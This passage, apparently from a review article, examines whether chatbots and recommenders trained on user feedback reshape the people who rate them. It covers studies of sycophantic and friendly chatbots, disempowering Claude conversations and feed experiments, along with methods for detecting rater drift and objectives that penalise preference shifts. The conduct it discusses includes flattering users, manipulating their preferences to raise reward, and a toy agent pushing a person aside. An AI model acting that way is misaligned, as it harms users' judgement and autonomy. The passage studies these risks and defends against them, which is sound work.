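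If such changes fed back into the score, people's ratings of the chatbot should have risen over the three weeks. The only rating that rose was how understood people felt by the chatbot, which increased in both the sycophantic and neutral groups even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. The sycophantic chatbot's helpfulness ratings, which are probably closer to a thumbs-up, were higher than the neutral one's throughout but did not increase.

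Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that people's liking for a chatbot and their desire for more of it can change in opposite directions. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if they were building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a conversation every weekday for four weeks.

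In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Helpfulness ratings did not differ. But at the end of the month, people who had used the friendly versions wanted future AI companionship more than those who had used the cold ones, by about six points. Their sadness at the end of conversations had also grown faster.

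The wish for future companionship is the closest thing in these studies to a preference change, but it did not come with higher ratings. If a company had trained on ratings after each conversation, the friendly versions would have lost most of their lead. Training on how often users return might have produced a different result, since people who want more of a chatbot may come back even if they enjoy it less. The study couldn't test this because participants talked to the chatbot on a fixed schedule.

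Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

It is also unclear how long any of these changes last. The month-long and three-week studies had no follow-up after the period of use ended. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people hold just one conversation and questioned them a month later. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on their wish for companionship, so a single exposure may be too little, or its effects may fade. Cheng and colleagues measured effects just after one conversation, and some of those could fade too.

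### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Usage data can show what people approve of outside an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could disempower the user. A conversation could do this by distorting the user's beliefs, or by leading them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions and actions. In one pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them almost unchanged.

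Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own, which a thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message could not reflect.

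The share of rated conversations with potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't commit to a cause. Different users may have started leaving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. The figures measure potential rather than actual harm because the researchers usually couldn't see what users believed or did before and after a conversation.

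High ratings for these conversations matter only if they influence training. Sharma and colleagues did not retrain a chatbot on the ratings, but they tested a model of human preferences that its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. So a bias like the one in the ratings can persist in a model used for training, even when developers try to prevent it.

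### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media feeds match the full loop more closely, because their ranking algorithms learn from the clicks and reactions of the same people who read them. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics and Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which consenting users got a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarization.

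Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed about 23,000 people less content from sources that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

These results are good evidence against large, quickly reversible effects on political attitudes, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of earlier ranking. If an algorithm has lastingly changed someone's opinions, three months without it may not change them back.

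In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some political questions. People who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. One possible reason is that the algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see after the algorithm was turned off.

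Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also found an effect among users of X. They used a browser extension to show people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or opposition to democratic norms. After about ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the ranking, so the experiment shows that a feed can change people, but not that doing so would increase a learning algorithm's reward.

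Political attitudes are hard to classify as either judgements or preferences. A user who becomes more critical of a policy may have new beliefs about its effects or may care about different things. The experiments on feeds mostly measured users' attitudes, not the reasons for them.

### The missing link

The table compares the studies on the three kinds of evidence needed.

| Study | Did real people's feedback train the system? | Did it change the people exposed to it? | Did that change raise the score? |
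|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No, the users were simulated | Only in one setting, as the researchers had scripted | Only as scripted |
| Wen and colleagues | In the reading task, but from other people | Not tested, since the outputs differed | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, along with other signals | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not from the participants | Yes, in judgement | Not tested |
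| Glickman and Sharot | Yes, but from other people | Yes, in judgement | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | Not from the participants | Yes, in judgement or preference | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not from the participants | Yes, probably in preference | Helpfulness ratings did not rise |
| Kirk and colleagues | Not from the participants | Yes, probably in preference | No, liking fell |
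| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in political attitudes | Not tested |

No published study seems to have shown all three in one system. The experiment on X comes closest, because X's algorithm learns from users' engagement, and people who switched to the algorithm changed their opinions and used the platform more. But they may have used it more only because the algorithm chose more engaging posts. To show that the change in opinion raised engagement, researchers would have to show the same feed to people whose opinions had changed and to similar people whose opinions hadn't, then compare how much each group engaged.

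For chatbots, such a study would mean repeatedly retraining a model on real users' ratings and checking whether those users had changed. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment with real users but thought it would be very expensive, and possibly unethical given the harmful behaviour they were studying. Companies that already retrain on ratings could run such a study more cheaply. Meta's experiment used live users' heart reactions for training, but its published results don't show whether those users came to judge the chatbot differently.

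## Signs of reactivity and the tests that detect them

A company that retrains a chatbot on ratings could check whether its raters have changed without running a full experiment on the feedback loop. It would need anchor items and unexposed raters, which ordinary ratings don't provide. An *anchor item*, such as an old chatbot reply, stays exactly the same while raters judge it repeatedly. If its ratings change, the raters have probably changed. An *unexposed rater* has not used the system and can serve as a comparison. Both detect change only after people have used the system, unlike unit tests of a learning algorithm or forecasts of preference shift.

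### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Change it suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of anchor items rise | Reporting, judgement or preference | Raters recognize the items, are tired, or have tried a worse product elsewhere |
| Ratings rise but independent outcomes do not | Reporting, judgement or preference | The outcomes take longer to appear, or the system has improved in ways they don't measure |
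| The gap between exposed and unexposed raters widens | Reporting, judgement or preference | Different kinds of people use the system, or users are enjoying a novelty that will wear off |
| Answers become less varied | Preference or population | The instructions are clearer, or the system's outputs are more alike |
| Answers shift with the wording of the question | Reporting, often with no settled preference behind the answer | The two wordings mean slightly different things |
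| Different people respond | Population | The company has entered a new country or moved the feedback button |

The last sign is the easiest to check because it requires only records of who left ratings. If approval has risen overall but not among people who left ratings in both January and June, the rise is probably due to a change in who leaves ratings.

An independent outcome is a measure of success that doesn't depend on the raters. For the writing chatbot, teachers could mark essays without knowing which students had used it. If approval rises for six months and the marks don't, users may have become more lenient. But the chatbot may also have become faster or more pleasant to use, which wouldn't affect the marks.

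An average rating can hide a loss of variety in the ratings. Suppose half the raters give a blunt reply two stars and half give it four. If they all later give it three, the average stays the same but the disagreement has disappeared.

A company can also search its labels for a particular bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimated how each preference label affects a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. To look for flattery, the researchers used 171 comparisons in which the preferred reply was helpful without being flattering. They treated a label as suspect if it increased the reward model's errors on this set. When they planted labels that favoured flattery, this method found them more reliably than several alternatives, including asking GPT-4o. Human annotators also checked 100 labels the method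 had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be wrong.

A company could compare the share of suspect labels in January and June. The result would depend on who chose the trusted comparisons, and a rise might only mean that the chatbot had begun to flatter raters more.

### Repeated anchor items

A test with anchor items has four steps:

1. Before releasing the system, the company chooses replies of varied quality, including some flattering ones and some blunt ones, and collects ratings of them.
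2. It keeps these replies out of training and mixes them with new ones, so that raters can't tell which are old.
3. It collects ratings of them again at intervals, using the same form and instructions.
4. It counts how many ratings have risen and how many have fallen.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project.

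The fourth step matters because people often change their answers without drifting in any direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, used hidden repeats to check two annotators who marked examples as annoying or not. The first annotator gave 61 of 80 repeated items the same label as before, and the second did so for 67. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which is no sign of drift.

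The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to something else, which could easily be chance. But the same annotator found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. Eighty repeats were too few to confirm or rule out a change of that size.

Raters can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One of them improved over the first few images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this person as an example of drift, so the case doesn't show how common the pattern is. But if an anchor item always came last, its ratings could reflect tiredness, so anchors should appear at random positions.

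Many companies have one AI model judge another's answers, and when the average score falls, either the product or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors the judge with anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people labelled before monitoring began and that the judge regularly rescores. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed. The method detected a real change in the judge's version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

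A common way to monitor for drift is to repeat a statistical test at the 5% level whenever a new observation arrives. Li also found that this method raised an alarm in 75% of runs on data in which nothing had changed, because each new test added another chance of a false alarm.

Li's alternative works like betting that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. A company that looks at its anchor ratings every day needs a method with this kind of guarantee, or it needs to set a date in advance for a single test.

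Anchor items are less reliable with people than with an AI judge, because people may remember an item, and their standards can change for reasons unrelated to the system. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* gives the example of a patient who rates back pain at 5 out of 10. After experiencing renal colic, which is far more painful, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. Similarly, a user who has tried a terrible chatbot might rate an old reply from a good chatbot higher than before.

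When people rate something that can't be held fixed, such as their own health, researchers sometimes use a *then-test*. Howard and colleagues proposed it in their study of dogmatism. After the programme, participants rated how dogmatic they had been before it. The difference between this rating and the one they gave before the programme estimates how far their standards moved. But people may guess their past state from their present one and from how much they expected to change. A chatbot company can avoid this problem by showing raters the old reply itself.

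### Fresh raters

To allow for outside influences, a company can have raters who have not been exposed to the system judge the same anchor items at the same times as its users. If both groups' ratings rise equally, the cause is probably something other than the system. Recruiting new unexposed raters each time ensures that none of them remembers the items.

However, people who are new to a system are often new to rating as well, and that can affect their answers. The main US employment survey interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Households at every stage should represent the same population, but *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) found that in the first half of 2014, the unemployment rate was 7.5% among those in their first month and 6.1% among those in their last.

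The gap had grown sharply when the government redesigned the survey in 1994. The economists calculate that higher nonresponse, which changes who is counted, could explain up to 45% of that jump. People's answers also seem to have changed. After the redesign, people who had already been interviewed several times became less likely to say they were looking for work, even if they had only recently become jobless. Canada's survey showed no such gap, so repeated questioning doesn't always have this effect.

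A company comparing its users with raters who haven't used its chatbot should give both groups about the same amount of practice at rating. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of practice for the effect of the chatbot.

### Randomized exposure

People choose whether to use a chatbot, so users and non-users may differ from the start. Random assignment solves this problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google used it to study whether people were learning to ignore search advertisements:

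1. Google randomly assigned users to two versions of the search page for a long period, often about three months.
2. It then showed both groups the same version.
3. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier.

The second step separates a change in the users from the immediate effect of the page. People may click less on a page simply because its advertisements are poor. If they still click less than other users when everybody sees the same page, the users have changed.

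To follow the change as it happened, Google also showed the new version to a different random set of users each day. Until that day, these users had almost always seen the old version. Google compared them with users who had seen the new version for months, on a day when both groups were seeing it.

After each of ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements. Partly because of such results, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. This is strong evidence that a system can change how its users respond to it, and that a company can measure the change. It looks mostly like a judgement change, since people probably learned whether the advertisements were worth clicking. But Google measured group averages rather than individual users, so people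 leaving a group could also have contributed.

In a short experiment, a novelty effect can look like a lasting change. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. After an app update, one group saw a special page about the changes and the other saw the regular page. The special page affected views of the regular page at first, but the effect shrank quickly and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week.

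### A worked comparison

Suppose a company randomly gives some people access to its chatbot and asks others not to use it. Both groups rate an anchor reply that flatters the user, at the start and again after six months.

| Group | Approval at the start | Approval after six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Unexposed | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The unexposed group shows roughly what would have happened without the chatbot, so the estimated effect of exposure is 12 − 2 = 10 points. A company that looked only at its own users would have estimated 12 points.

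If each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 independent answers, each has a variance of at most 0.25/1,000. The variances add up, so the standard error of the 10-point estimate is at most

√(4 × 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To detect a smaller difference of three points with similar confidence, the company would need far more data, about 10,000 answers for each percentage.

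Random assignment doesn't prevent a population change later in the study. If exposed people who dislike flattery stop answering, approval in their group will rise. The company should therefore try to get final ratings from everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

If dropout doesn't explain the difference, the company still has to find out whether users' judgement, preferences or reporting changed. It could plant a factual error in a flattering reply and offer users a reward for finding it. If exposed users found the error less often than unexposed ones, their judgement would probably have changed. If they found it just as often but still preferred the reply, a change in their preferences would be more likely. If a rise in ratings disappeared when users rated anonymously, that would suggest a change in what they reported.

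### Adding noise to a live predictor

Some systems are hard to withhold from anyone because other software depends on them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed leaving such a system on and adding small random amounts to its predictions.

In one of Wager and colleagues' examples, a search engine predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them. It features the results it predicts are news, which attracts more clicks and raises the next prediction. They define feedback as the difference between the next prediction and what it would have been if the system had never published any predictions. Nobody can observe what it would have been. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't isolate feedback, because a popular result will have a high prediction on both days even without it.

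Random noise avoids this problem because it is unrelated to anything else about the item. If tomorrow's prediction depends on today's noise, the published prediction must have affected the world. When feedback is proportional to the prediction, its strength is

β = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

Suppose the film site has 10,000 films and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to display its prediction 0.2 points too high or too low. If users' ratings move by half of any change in the displayed prediction, the next predictions will be 0.1 points higher on average for the films shown too high and 0.1 lower for those shown too low. Dividing this 0.2-point gap by the 0.4-point difference in the displayed predictions gives 0.5, the strength of the feedback.

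The standard error of β is the standard deviation of the next predictions divided by the product of the noise's standard deviation and the square root of the number of items. If the film site's next predictions have a standard deviation of 2, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 10,000 items, the standard error is 2/(0.2 × 100) = 0.1. The site can reduce this error by first removing the part of tomorrow's predictions that today's explain. If that leaves a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.025. With many items, the noise can therefore be small enough that users hardly notice it.

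Feedback can also be stronger at some levels than others, for example if the site promotes only films with a prediction above 8. For such cases, Wager and colleagues assume that

next prediction = prediction without feedback + f(published prediction)

and estimate the curve f in three steps:

1. Add noise to each prediction, publish the result, and record the next prediction.
2. Estimate the average next prediction for each level of the original one.
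3. Fit f to the remaining differences, using the noise added to each prediction.

The noise reveals how f varies but not its overall level. If displaying any prediction raised every rating by one point, ratings would rise equally for films with high and low noise, and the method would detect no feedback. It would also miss the effect of a chatbot that made its users equally generous towards every reply. When the method detects feedback, it doesn't show which of the four kinds of change is responsible.

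Wager and colleagues tried the method in a pilot study of a classifier from a working search engine. Engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this could create feedback loops. The researchers took about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs and used half to fit the classifier. They added artificial feedback to the other half, using about six rules that raised some inputs after a high prediction, and simulated five periods with added noise.

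The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not fit its assumptions exactly. In a separate simulation without feedback, it correctly found almost none. The pilot is good evidence that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but the researchers had added the feedback themselves. They did not find any in the live search engine.

### Unstable answers

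All these tests are harder to interpret if people had no settled opinion in the first place. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart had little to do with each other. Researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers in RLHF data are like this, and they distinguish four types of response, illustrated here with scores out of 100 that the same person gave to the same reply:

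| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference while answering | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
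| Genuine preference | The answer reflects a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

Four proposed consistency checks are meant to identify non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two replies, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. Inconsistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences.

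Ghafouri and colleagues applied two of the checks to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These figures cover only answers that changed, so they don't show that most ratings fail to reflect a genuine preference. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange.

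The data for the wording check came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases and by 15 or less in 71%.

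Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

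The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed from the all-annotator panels on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it is based on how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of different severity, so a careful annotator who gives a mild prompt 20 and a dangerous one 90 can look inconsistent, while someone who gives both 90 looks consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful. Removing the others might then discard careful judgements, and would itself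 be a population change caused by the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Consistency checks still help detect drift because they show how often a rater's answers change without it. If a quarter of the answers normally change from one week to the next, a single changed answer means little, and only many answers changing mostly in the same direction would suggest drift.

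### Why more raters may not help

In their audit framework for annotators under stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for a shift that averaging can't remove. Suppose a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters in an altered state, and this state makes them more likely to choose a certain kind of reply by an amount δ. If p₀ is the share of raters who would otherwise choose it, the observed share is

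p = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of comparisons come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting reply, that reply's share of choices rises by three percentage points. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this shift, even if the raters answer independently.

Raters who share conditions may also give correlated answers, which doesn't change the three-point shift but makes it harder to measure. For groups of n correlated answers, statisticians divide the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

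The same correction can change the conclusion of the worked comparison. Suppose each set of 1,000 answers came from 100 people who rated ten similar replies each, with a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers. The design effect would be 3.7 and the standard error would rise from 3.2 to about 6.1 points, so a difference of 10 points could plausibly be due to chance.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for ratings that drift during a session, and for many raters changing at once when the instructions or the supply of distressing material changes. They warn that testing a reward model on new comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because the test data would contain the same shift. They also predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer replies that offer unconditional validation. Only companies with records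 of individual raters could test this prediction.

The framework proposes this hypothesis without testing it. Even its planned pilot would only check whether certain measures of emotional style work on public models, not whether raters' stress caused that style.

### Lasting changes and missing comparisons

A lasting change in preference can pass every consistency test. Someone who has gradually come to want encouragement instead of criticism may choose the encouraging reply today and next month, whichever reply appears first and however the question is worded. The tests would correctly classify this as a genuine preference, but only ratings from before the change, or a comparison with similar people who never used the system, could show that it used to be different.

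Such people become scarce once a system is widely used, and those who remain may be unusual, perhaps because they distrust technology. A company can plan for this by keeping a random group unexposed from the start. Facebook began a similar experiment in 2013, in which 0.5% of its users see no advertisements. But a chatbot company can't stop its comparison group from using a competitor's product or reading emails that colleagues wrote with a chatbot. If such exposure had raised approval in the unexposed group by eight points instead of two, the estimated effect in the worked comparison would have fallen from 10 points to four.

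None of the tests shows whether a change is bad. Some Google users learned to ignore poor advertisements, which reduced the company's clicks, but they were probably right to do so. A chatbot might likewise teach its users to notice weak arguments, which would lower their ratings of old anchor replies. The tests would detect this change as readily as a growing taste for flattery.

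## Ways to limit unwanted influence on raters, and their costs

A company that finds its raters have changed still has to decide whether it should have prevented the change. Imagine two users of the writing chatbot. One dislikes being corrected, but after a month of corrections she can spot weak arguments herself and wants more feedback. The other dislikes flattery at first but looks forward to it after a month. Most people would welcome her change and object to his. But if both users gave the replies one star at the start and five at the end, training a system on stars would reward it equally for producing either change.

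### Why the scores can't settle the question

Carroll and colleagues (2024) build a general argument on two cases described earlier, Bob's conspiracy feed and Diana's exercise trainer, which have identical rewards and effects on the person. In the argument, a coin toss decides whether a system serves Bob or Diana. Any rule based only on the rewards and the chances of change must prescribe the same behaviour for both. If the right course is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule will be wrong for one of them.

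One reply is that the cases are described incompletely. A designer could add whether the system told the truth or whether the person had asked for help, which might distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that something is missing, but they doubt that anyone could record everything relevant for a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. Someone would also have to decide how much honesty and consent matter. Diana, for example, may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone on the couch.

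### Eight objectives

People's preferences can change over time, so anyone who chooses a training objective also chooses which of their past, present and future preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Overruling what people want now | It rewards making people easier to please |
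| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Relying on early, poorly informed views | It ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Gaining from a change in the person's standards | It can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Lock-in, since people may still develop by themselves | It gives up on helping people develop further, and can still reward harmful influence |
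| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural development | All influence | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Plans that pay off through later changes | It allows clickbait and flattery, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One "correct" self, such as a better-informed one | Deferring to mistaken or manipulated selves | Someone has to choose that self, and the system may still push the person away from it |
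| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Any outcome that one of these selves finds worse than inaction | It often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. RLHF partly resembles both final and myopic reward, because annotators usually judge a single reply after reading it. These matches are approximate, but they suggest that common training methods already favour particular selves, whether or not their designers intended this.

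### Locking in the initial preferences

Learning a person's preferences once and then freezing them means the system can gain nothing by changing the standards it is judged by, but the result depends on when the learning happens. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. The frozen standards give 100 points for showing him conspiracy material and −100 for leaving him alone, so over ten rounds the system earns 1,000 points by showing him the material every time.

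If Bob loses interest in round five, the system still uses his old preferences to score its choices. It shows him the material again, although he would now give it −100, and this turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Relearning his preferences every month might not prevent this, because the company would probably measure the preferences its system had maintained. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial views might keep encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

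Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't always preserve those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. By his initial standards, the assistant should do so and keep him at it. But becoming a poet changes his preferences, and he then hates the life and gives it −10 points at every step.

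### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow only influence that is clearly good. A policy π passes if

expected reward of π by the standards of θ ≥ expected reward of inaction by the standards of θ

for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making another worse off.

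This protects Bob. By his original standards, each conspiracy item lowers the score by 110 points compared with inaction, so any policy that shows him one fails. But Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her, and inaction is the only acceptable policy in both cases.

The rule also forbids actions that would be unacceptable to a self the user could have become but never did. For example, Bob might enjoy fact-checks that a conspiracy theorist would find worse than nothing. The rule would forbid the system from showing them to Bob merely because it could have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The rule would work better for something like a language lesson, which a student might prefer to no lesson both before and after learning from it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action satisfies the rule, designers should consider whether to build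 the system at all.

### Forecasting preference shifts

An earlier proposal accepts that nobody can define good influence in full and tries to keep people close to changes that seem fairly safe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, forecast how a new recommender would change its users before a company releases it. The method has three steps:

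1. The company collects logs of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
2. It trains a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training uses an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices, and adjusts the network until its estimates predict the choices in the logs.
3. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts the user's choice, and that choice joins the history for the next round.

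The forecasts need a baseline. Ideally, this would be how people's preferences would change if they could see all the available content and choose what to look at. Nobody can do this, so the researchers instead use the changes that occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*.

The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three values for each item the user chooses: its value under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Suppose these values are 8, 2 and 3 for a boxing video, and 5, 6 and 6 for a cooking video. The penalized recommender favours the cooking video, which totals 17 against 13 for boxing, whereas a recommender that counts only current engagement favours the boxing video.

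Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences towards those regions. The table gives totals averaged over 1,000 users. The "long-horizon" recommender was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement over time.

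| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so that they liked its choices. Judged by users' initial preferences, those choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut engagement by about 30%. The researchers consider this loss slight, but a company might not. The penalized version's high sum is also unsurprising, since training maximized that sum.

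These figures come from recommenders trained and tested with the simulation's true rules for how users change, which no company would know. When the researchers trained the recommenders on forecasts instead, the penalized long-horizon recommender still had a true sum of 15.52. But the forecasts overestimated the unpenalized one's sum, putting it at 7.17 instead of 3.36. They still ranked the two correctly, which would help a company choose between them, but a company that used them to decide whether a single recommender was safe enough to release could be badly misled.

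### Is a random feed the same as no feed?

A random recommender is a questionable baseline for how users would behave without the platform. It stops the platform from choosing items strategically, but users still see only what is in the platform's catalogue. If 60% of the videos are about football, about 60% of a random feed will be too. Without the platform, a user might read a newspaper, talk to friends or search for a topic she already cares about.

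In the simulation, random recommendations weren't neutral. Users who received them drifted towards the region opposite the one where engagement-seeking recommenders pushed people. Random replies from a chatbot would be useless, so a randomly chosen group without access to the chatbot would be a better comparison.

Even a perfect forecast of natural change would not show which changes are good. A user might naturally drift towards gambling, and the penalty would then discourage a recommender from steering him away. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will penalize some harmless or helpful influence. They also built their simulation so that manipulation increases the recommender's reward, so their results don't show how much manipulation to expect on a real platform.

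### Removing the reward for changing people

The penalty discourages a system from changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes that a system should gain nothing from changing them. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no ethical way to rank them.

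A path-specific objective divides the effects of an action into those that pass through the delicate part and those that don't, and rewards only the latter. The score of an action *a* is

U(a, Z₀)

where U is the total reward and Z₀ is the course that the delicate part would have taken under some default action. For a recommender, this means counting the clicks an article would bring if the reader's preferences had developed as they would have by default.

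In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

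However, if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the shorter route. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as sensible flexibility, but it has an awkward consequence for chatbots. If users come to like flattery by accident, a system that takes their current tastes as its starting point will flatter them more.

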